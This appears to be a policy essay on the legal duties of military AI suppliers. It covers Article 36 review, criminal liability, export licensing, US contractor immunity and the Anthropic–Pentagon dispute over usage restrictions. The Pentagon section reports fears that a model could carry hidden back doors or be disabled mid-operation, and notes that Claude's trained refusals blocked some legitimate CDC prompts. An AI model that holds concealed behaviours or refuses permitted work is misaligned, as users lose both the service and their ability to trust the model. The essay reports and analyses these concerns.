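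The duty begins when a state becomes involved. In traditional British procurement, the ministry identifies a need, writes requirements and holds its first legal review when it decides to commit money, at a stage called "initial gate". With many AI products, however, investors now pay for the development and the company looks for a military customer afterwards. Sari and Evans quote Anduril as saying "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". Article 36 may cover a company's work if the government funds or sponsors it, but it does not apply to work the company does independently. If private investors paid for the strike drone, its first British review would come when the UK decided to buy it. By then, the company would have trained the recognition model and settled how the drone switches between asking for approval and attacking by itself.

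The target-nomination software might never get a legal review. Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, and Sari and Evans argue that software which merely informs a commander's decision is none of these. If its nominations went straight to the units that carry out strikes, with no decision in between, they think it could reasonably be called a method of attack. The software's legal category therefore depends on whether the officer's approval is a decision. A supplier that relies on the approval step to keep its product outside Article 36 is in a weak position if its own interface gives the officer only four seconds and a tightly cropped image.

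Article 36 review also concerns only use. If a review finds that using a system would be unlawful in certain circumstances, the state may not use it in those circumstances, but Article 36 does not stop anyone from building or keeping it.

Sari and Evans call the result an "innovation-obligation gap", in which industry has most of the technical knowledge, while government has the legal obligations and most of the legal expertise. If lawyers find a serious problem late, the buyer must pay for a redesign, restrict how the system is used or abandon it. The more urgently the armed forces need the system, the stronger the pressure to interpret the law generously instead. Under British guidance, developers should obtain their own legal advice. Sari and Evans object that a company cannot decide what the UK's obligations mean, and they want the ministry to tell industry much earlier what it expects.

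Many suppliers lack the legal expertise for this work. Bruun and Goussac found in *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) that even large companies such as Palantir and Lockheed Martin barely mention humanitarian law on their websites and recruitment pages. A sensible supplier would ask its first likely buyer for a legal opinion while the design can still change, though no rule obliges it to.

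### Aiding a war crime

Criminal law applies directly to the people in a company. Under the UK's Geneva Conventions Act 1957, it is an offence for anyone, in or outside the UK, to commit a "grave breach" of the conventions or to aid, abet or procure one. Grave breaches include wanton destruction of property and launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive harm to civilians. These crimes concern how a system is used, so bad design is relevant only when it helps someone to commit one.

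Sari and Evans test the law on an imaginary case from a set of training cards that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to develop. A commander launches an urgent strike on the recommendation of a decision-support system. The system's data or analysis about civilian movements is flawed, the system does not highlight its uncertainty, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans conclude that a commander who relies on the output without good reason to trust it, and who ignores other available information, violates the law however poor the system is. They add that people at the supplier might be criminally liable in such a case for aiding a disproportionate attack.

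The second conclusion is harder to defend than the first. The grave breach requires the attacker to know that the harm will be excessive. A commander whom the software misled about the number of civilians probably did not know this, so there may be no grave breach for the supplier to have aided, even though the attack was unlawful. Aiding liability is therefore a weak way to hold a supplier responsible for a display that hides uncertainty, because the display keeps the commander from having the required knowledge.

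The SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines whether international courts could try developers. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it could try an engineer or a manager but not the company. The most promising charge is assisting someone else's crime. The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a war crime, including by providing the means, and the assistance can take place far from the crime and well before it.

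A prosecutor would first have to connect the design work to an armed conflict, which is difficult if the engineer finished the model in peacetime but easier if the company upgraded it during the war. The prosecutor would also have to show that the work had a substantial effect on the crime. This could be hard because commanders may have changed the settings since, and the developers may be spread across several firms. One theory is that the developer helped to build a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, but lawyers have not agreed what would make an autonomous weapon fit that description. The case would be stronger against a developer who helped the armed force set the targeting parameters for particular operations.

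Proving intent is harder still. Bo and colleagues explain that a court would normally need proof that a developer knew about the conflict and that the work would assist a crime before convicting the developer of assisting a war crime. The Rome Statute also requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the knowledge requirement. But an engineer who ships the tight crop to meet a deadline, while worrying that an officer will eventually fail to notice a school, is not acting for the purpose of helping anyone bomb schools.

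Lower standards, such as recklessness or negligence, would make more suppliers liable. International tribunals have accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but many scholars think the Rome Statute generally excludes it. Negligence is not enough under either the Rome Statute or Additional Protocol I, though some states punish certain negligent war crimes under their own laws. Suppliers are far more likely to be careless than to intend a war crime, so international criminal law does not cover most of the wrongs they are likely to commit.

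The people most exposed to prosecution are probably those who keep maintaining a product after credible reports that the buyer is using it to attack civilians. The conflict has already begun, each update is a separate act of assistance, and the reports make it hard for them to claim ignorance. Even then, a prosecution could fail because of the Rome Statute's purpose requirement.

Some lawyers want courts to extend liability further. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges adapt two existing doctrines, accessory liability and command responsibility, which holds superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Their case study is the Gaza conflict, including Israel's use of the decision-support systems Lavender and Gospel. Others have instead proposed strict liability, which would need no proof of a guilty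 state of mind. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog in October, discusses the possible liability of companies that provide AI targeting systems. Bo and colleagues describe the question of developers' liability as novel, so a supplier's lawyer has no settled case law to rely on for either side.

### Acting on a state's instructions

A company's conduct counts in law as a state's conduct if the company acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. Sari and Evans give the example of a business that runs an AI platform and cloud services for the Ministry of Defence. The UK must ensure that this work complies with the law of war to the extent that the ministry directs it.

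Attributing conduct to a state can make it easier to hold someone answerable, because state responsibility, unlike criminal liability, does not generally depend on intent. According to Boutin, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer assurances that it will not happen again, and make reparation. These duties fall on the state, and they affect the company mainly through the contract terms and instructions that a careful ministry would impose. SIPRI researchers point out that the law of war may also expose a supplier's staff and premises to attack, though this is a danger to the company rather than a duty.

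### Export licences

Export controls apply to suppliers more directly. A supplier may need a licence to export military AI systems, software and technology from the UK, and the government will refuse one if the export would be inconsistent with the country's international obligations. Criterion 2(c) of its licensing rules also requires it to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the law of war.

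Export controls bind the company, but the licensing test concerns what the customer is likely to do. Good design can support a licence application. If a strike drone has geographical limits that the buyer cannot remove, the exporter can argue that some kinds of misuse are less likely. The application should still fail if the buyer has a record of attacking hospitals. Export controls do not cover sales to the supplier's own government. British rules cover electronic transfers, so a company that sends updated models to a foreign customer should check whether the original licence covers them.

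Sari and Evans describe industry's indirect obligations as limited and often not very effective. Export licensing still gives a supplier's lawyer more influence than most other routes, because the refusal of a licence can stop a sale before anyone is hurt.

### Standards that companies are only asked to follow

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) state that companies should respect the standards of humanitarian law in armed conflict. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, makes the same recommendation in its 2023 Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and adds that companies should carry out enhanced due diligence where there is conflict or a heightened risk of gross abuses. Neither text is binding. *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* (Gauld, 2025) explains that international law generally deals with business through such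 "soft law" and places binding obligations on governments. When companies face criminal or civil liability, it is usually under national law.

Sari and Evans read the OECD Guidelines as excluding design and development in peacetime, because the recommendation on humanitarian law applies "in situations of armed conflict". A supplier would be unwise to rely much on this reading, because due diligence that starts only when a war begins comes too late to change the training data. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines also run national contact points, which hear complaints against companies. These cannot order compensation, but their published findings can embarrass a company in front of investors and buyers.

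The Montreux Document of 2008 concerns private military and security companies, and almost 60 states support it. It creates no new obligations, but it recognises that states must ensure that the companies they hire respect the law of war, that companies must obey the rules that apply to them under national law, and that their staff must comply too. It is uncertain whether the document covers AI suppliers. It may well cover a company that maintains and operates a weapon system. On a wide reading, it may also cover the provider of a language model that supports a military application, such as the models in the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform.

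The wide reading faces a difficulty because the two industries differ. *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation* (2026), also on Opinio Juris, contrasts armed contractors, the older concern, who are physically present, with AI companies, which make decisions about data, software architecture, interfaces and maintenance. These decisions do not directly involve force, but they shape how an army sees the battlefield. Rules for guards at a checkpoint offer little help to a programmer choosing how wide to crop an image.

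### The EU excludes military systems

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. But Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble justifies this partly by describing public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. International law requires little of designers, however, so the exclusion leaves a large gap.

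The Act's exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the maker of the target-nomination software sells a version to police forces or disaster agencies, it has to check that version against the Act. A company that places a general-purpose language model on the European civilian market also has duties under the Act, whatever its military customers do with the model. Some of the resulting documentation would be useful to a military buyer, but the Act gives the buyer no right to it for a purely military system.

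### The American contractor defence

Product liability law concerns design directly. In many US states, people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker, and the defect can be a bad design. Military suppliers have a powerful defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned inside the aircraft. His father argued, among other things, that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, an appeals court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, accepted that federal law can protect a contractor from such claims. (It sent the case back for the lower court to clarify its reasoning.)

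The majority reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, which are for the government to make, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. The defence has three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

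Suppose a US officer approves a strike from the target-nomination software's list, and the strike kills American soldiers whom the software had labelled as enemy forces. Their families sue, claiming that the tight crop hid markings that would have identified the vehicles as friendly.

To meet the first condition, the supplier would need evidence that officials had considered and approved the crop, or at least a specification precise enough to determine it. It should have shown them the width of the crop, the alternatives, how each affected officers' accuracy and speed, and the rules for ranking entries and wording explanations. A signature on a two-hundred-page document may not be enough, since a federal appeals court held in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) that a government rubber stamp is not approval. The Supreme Court also observed in *Boyle* that if an official orders stock helicopters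 by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. It may likewise have had no significant interest in the crop if the supplier developed its software privately and sold it as a finished product. That business model avoids early legal review, but it can also weaken this defence.

The second condition requires the software to match what the government approved. Inspection can largely establish this for a helicopter, but software changes, and a new recognition model can alter the scores without changing how the screen looks. The supplier would need to record which version was running on the day of the strike, disclose every change that affects approved features and obtain fresh approval where necessary. If the specification limits the rate of false identifications and the updated model exceeds that limit, the defence fails.

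The third condition requires the most candour from the supplier. It would have to disclose the error rates it had measured for each type of vehicle and terrain, any conditions in which the model performed badly, and cases where the language model gave a confident explanation for a wrong label. If trials had shown that officers missed markings outside the crop, it would have to report that too. A general statement that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough, because the government already knows that. The language model's maker may know about other failures, so the supplier should ask about them and pass on what it learns.

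The Court included the duty to warn because immunity would otherwise encourage manufacturers to conceal risks. But that duty covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tests whether officers can spot errors has less to disclose. The moral duty of care also covers dangers the company could have discovered at reasonable cost.

Foreign civilians face a further obstacle in the legal exception for the combatant activities of the armed forces. After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives of some of the victims sued the government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court relied on this exception to dismiss the claims against both. Courts have since disagreed about how far it protects contractors. American product liability law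 therefore offers little to many of the people whom a targeting error is most likely to kill.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could eventually fill some of these gaps. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

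States including Russia and the United States blocked the opening of negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty at a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

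Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposed mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome non-committal, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". Either way, suppliers are in the same practical position as of early December 2026, because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and a draft may not be ready until 2028.

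The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, includes realistic testing, operator training, and measures against biased data and automation bias. Suppliers would do much of this work in practice, but the draft's provision on responsibility names "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals", not companies. The provision calls for considering their responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle, so "individuals" could include an engineer, but only to the extent that existing law already makes the engineer responsible.

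The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that its agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript. Even a binding protocol would probably bind states first and leave each to write the corresponding rules for its own companies. A supplier that sells in several countries could then face a different version of the same duty in each.

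## Deciding which military uses to allow

Because so little law covers design, suppliers mostly decide for themselves which military uses to allow. A supplier can refuse military work, sell for any lawful use, or sell with usage restrictions, which are terms in its contract or policy that forbid certain uses. These restrictions may be the only way for the maker of a general-purpose model to influence human oversight, because other companies design the screens and weapons around the model.

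### Refusing military work

A company might refuse military customers because its owners or staff do not want to contribute to killing, or because it thinks its product is too unreliable for war. Refusal is also easy to administer, because a company with no military customers does not have to define "autonomous" or find out how its product is used on a secret network.

Google tried refusing some military uses while allowing others. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to identify objects in drone footage with AI, and Google supplied some of the technology. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and that June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep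 working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google removed it in February 2025, when its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Nobody outside the company had the power to block the change, because the pledge was Google's own policy rather than an agreement with anyone else. Project Maven had also continued after Google withdrew from it. Other contractors carried on the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir now supplies.

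A company's refusal to allow military use can also fail even if its policy doesn't change. A defence firm may build a general-purpose model into its own product without telling the model's maker, and anyone can download an openly published model. A company that wants to refuse military work therefore has to control its resellers as well as its sales staff.

### Selling for any lawful use

An "any lawful use" term lets the buyer use a system for anything the law permits. One argument for accepting such a term is that elected governments should set military policy. A more practical one is that soldiers need to know their software will work in an emergency, when they can't stop to check whether the supplier has forbidden the task. A supplier that accepts the term can put its effort into design, testing and honest warnings.

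The term is weak because a lawful use may still be beyond the product's abilities. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the buyer of the strike drone could set it to attack by itself even if the maker of the recognition model thought the model far too unreliable for that. The buyer's lawyers also usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. Since the buyer is a government, it may be able to change the rules after signing the contract.

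Usage restrictions are supposed to deal with these problems by letting a supplier sell for most purposes while excluding those for which the product is not ready or the law is inadequate. They fail if the terms are vague, if nobody can detect a breach, or if the buyer goes to a competitor. Anthropic ran into all three difficulties in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

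Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

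That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

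Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. His main argument for excluding surveillance was that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, though he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

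For a supplier, the argument about weapons is stronger than the one about surveillance. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, so it was well placed to judge what the model did badly. A company has no comparable expertise on whether surveillance law is adequate. The company may well be right, but voters and legislators have at least as good a claim to decide.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel a company to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the armed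 forces and the second that it is essential to them.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

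### The Pentagon's case

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" with hidden biases or back doors.

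Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Still, an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, so Michael had good reason to object to requiring such a call.

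An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

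The Pentagon's best argument is that a ministry cannot fully inspect a model it builds into its planning software, so it has to trust the maker, and Anthropic had announced that it did not want its model to serve certain lawful orders. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like physical hardware. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

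The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic's supporters can argue that the restrictions would not have interfered with anything the Pentagon planned to do. Officials can answer that their plans may change in a war, and that accepting two harmless restrictions from one supplier would encourage other suppliers to add their own.

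This gives the Pentagon a defensible reason to buy from someone else. It is a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic, partly because the worry about opaque models applies to every supplier. Models from a rival that signs an "any lawful use" contract are no easier to inspect. The government argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract permitted. Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

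### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. The case in California concerned a law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems. It also covered orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the orders and the designation under that law. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

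Lin's final ruling on 27 August went in Anthropic's favour on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Lin relied on the two years of good relations under the same restrictions, Michael's friendly email and the government's continued interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government had also retreated from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

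The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict.

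In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions but thought them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

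The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws have different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts did disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the social media orders, which attacked "Leftwing nut jobs" and "arrogance", whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal procurement decision.

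Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" with nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deception. Bot Mutiny reports her view that Congress had not aimed the law at suppliers that openly enforce limits the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading seems more natural, since a restriction printed in a contract is almost the opposite of sabotage. But the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" and did not attach "maliciously" to every verb in the list.

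Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

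The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bring the Pentagon back as a customer, because Lin also held that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

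Other suppliers have more to fear from the designation than from a lost contract. If a company insists on restrictions, defence contractors could be barred from using its product in their work for the Pentagon. If the licensor of the strike drone's recognition model were designated, the drone's maker would have to replace the model or lose its main customer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few start-ups could survive losses on that scale. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors.

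### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as replacements for Claude on classified systems. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added a passage on surveillance a few days later. Google's terms are known only from an April 2026 report by the technology publication The Information. News reports in February said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, but its contract is not public.

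| Supplier | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most military and intelligence uses | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance |
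| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight and control | Not intended for mass surveillance without the same oversight |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No limit made public | No limit made public |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to the rules that already bind the Pentagon. It applies only where some law or policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. If the Pentagon approved a drone that attacked by itself, the clause would probably permit OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the law and policy in force at signing, even if these later change. The extract supports that reading by citing the directive's date, but the clause would still allow any use that the 2023 version allows.

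A technical condition may achieve more. OpenAI agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, not for installation on weapons, and it keeps its own safety filters and involves security-cleared staff. A drone cannot use a model in a distant data centre if the enemy has jammed its radio link. But cloud-only supply would not keep the model out of the target-nomination software, which runs at a headquarters with a good connection. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor writing within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so his verdict deserves some caution.

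The surveillance passage is more substantial. It also covers personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, which addresses part of Amodei's complaint that existing law leaves gaps. But the word "intentionally" limits its protection, since an agency could collect a great deal about Americans while looking for someone else.

Google's reported wording is weaker still. Saying that a model is "not intended for" a use only describes an expectation. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Such language might help a Pentagon lawyer who already wanted to object to a plan, but it would not stop anyone determined to go ahead.

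None of these terms, including Anthropic's, addresses the case of an officer who has four seconds to approve a target. A language model in target-nomination software could write persuasive explanations for hundreds of wrong targets a day without breaching any published restriction on autonomous weapons, because a person approves each strike. Companies and officials spent months arguing about machines that attack by themselves, although language models are currently much more likely to be used in decision support.

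### Enforcing a restriction on a closed network

Armed forces run their most sensitive software on closed networks that outsiders cannot enter. According to Anthropic's evidence in the California case, which the government did not rebut, once the company has delivered a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts that users type. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring software cannot intervene. Lin concluded that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

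The evidence that Anthropic could not reach its model helped it win in California, because it meant the company could not sabotage the model during a battle. But it also meant that Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was obeying the restrictions. A supplier that could watch and stop every use could enforce its restrictions, but it would also have the power over operations that the Pentagon feared.

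Anthropic can partly address this problem by training a model to refuse certain tasks, since the refusals continue to work on a network the company never sees. The D.C. Circuit saw this ability as a source of risk. A deployed model does not change, but the majority observed that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Lin noted in reply to similar concerns that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. They may not find every hidden behaviour, but they can check for refusals the supplier has disclosed.

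Trained refusals are a crude way to enforce a contract. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then had to arrange access suited to the agency's work. A model can also fail to refuse a forbidden use, because it often doesn't receive the facts that make the use forbidden. The language model in the target-nomination software receives an image and a request to describe a vehicle. Nothing in that input shows whether an officer will study the description or another program will pass it straight to a drone.

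A supplier may also learn of a breach from journalists or partners. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after press reports about how the unit was using them. Anthropic tried to learn from a partner when it asked about the Venezuelan operation, and the Pentagon treated the question as evidence of hostility. A supplier that asks such questions without an agreed right to do so takes a risk.

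Even a restriction that a supplier cannot enforce can have some effect. Most officials try to follow the contracts they sign, and a written prohibition gives a cautious officer or lawyer something to cite. The Pentagon's resistance is weak evidence that it expected the terms to matter, although Hegseth may have been objecting more to the principle than to any practical effect. But a supplier should not tell the public that its technology "will not" be used in some way if it has only a promise it cannot check.

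### Three tests for a usable restriction

A supplier can improve on a bare promise by checking, before it signs, that the terms are defined, that someone can observe a breach, and that both sides have agreed on the consequence.

"Lethal autonomous warfare" is hard to apply without a definition. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered a particular overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Clear terms would have protected both sides. For the strike drone, the contract could allow the buyer to enable the mode that attacks without approval only against radar sites and only in areas that a named commander has certified as free of civilians. For the target-nomination software, it could forbid sending a target to a strike unit until an officer has opened the full image and recorded a decision. These terms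 describe events in the system, so the parties don't have to argue about what "autonomous" means. The contract should also set out any exceptions and name someone on the buyer's side who can grant them, so that the buyer doesn't have to call the supplier during an attack.

Someone also has to be able to detect a breach. The supplier usually cannot do this on a closed network, but the software can log each change of mode and each approval, and the buyer's inspectors or a security-cleared auditor can read the logs. The supplier might receive only a yearly statement of the number of breaches and whether the buyer had corrected them. It would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the unit being audited. A ban on "mass surveillance" is harder to audit than a ban on unapproved strikes, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of thousands of ordinary searches.

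A breach should have serious consequences, but they should not endanger troops. A supplier that threatened to switch off a model during an operation would confirm the Pentagon's worst fear, and on a closed network it could not carry out the threat anyway. The contract could require the buyer to investigate within thirty days and correct the fault. If the buyer failed to do so, the supplier could stop delivering new versions and end the contract after a fixed period long enough for the buyer to switch to another product. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers was a step towards such an arrangement, but he made it during a quarrel, when neither side had much reason to trust the other.

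Buyers still have to agree to these requirements, and the Pentagon's January memorandum rules out restrictions on lawful use in its AI contracts. A supplier to the Pentagon can instead propose the same requirements as conditions for reliable operation, supported by test results. For example, it could state that its model misidentifies one vehicle in twelve at dusk, so an officer must check the full image. Because this condition is based on how the product performs, an official can accept it without giving the company a veto over military policy.

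## Specifying what the human decides and when

The rule "an officer must check the full image" is clear enough for a contract but not for an engineer to build to. The engineer also has to know when during an attack the officer checks the image, how long the check may take, and what the software does if the officer doesn't respond. In engineering, a requirement is a statement precise enough to test whether the product meets it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons partly translates a broad duty into such requirements.

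### What Directive 3000.09 requires

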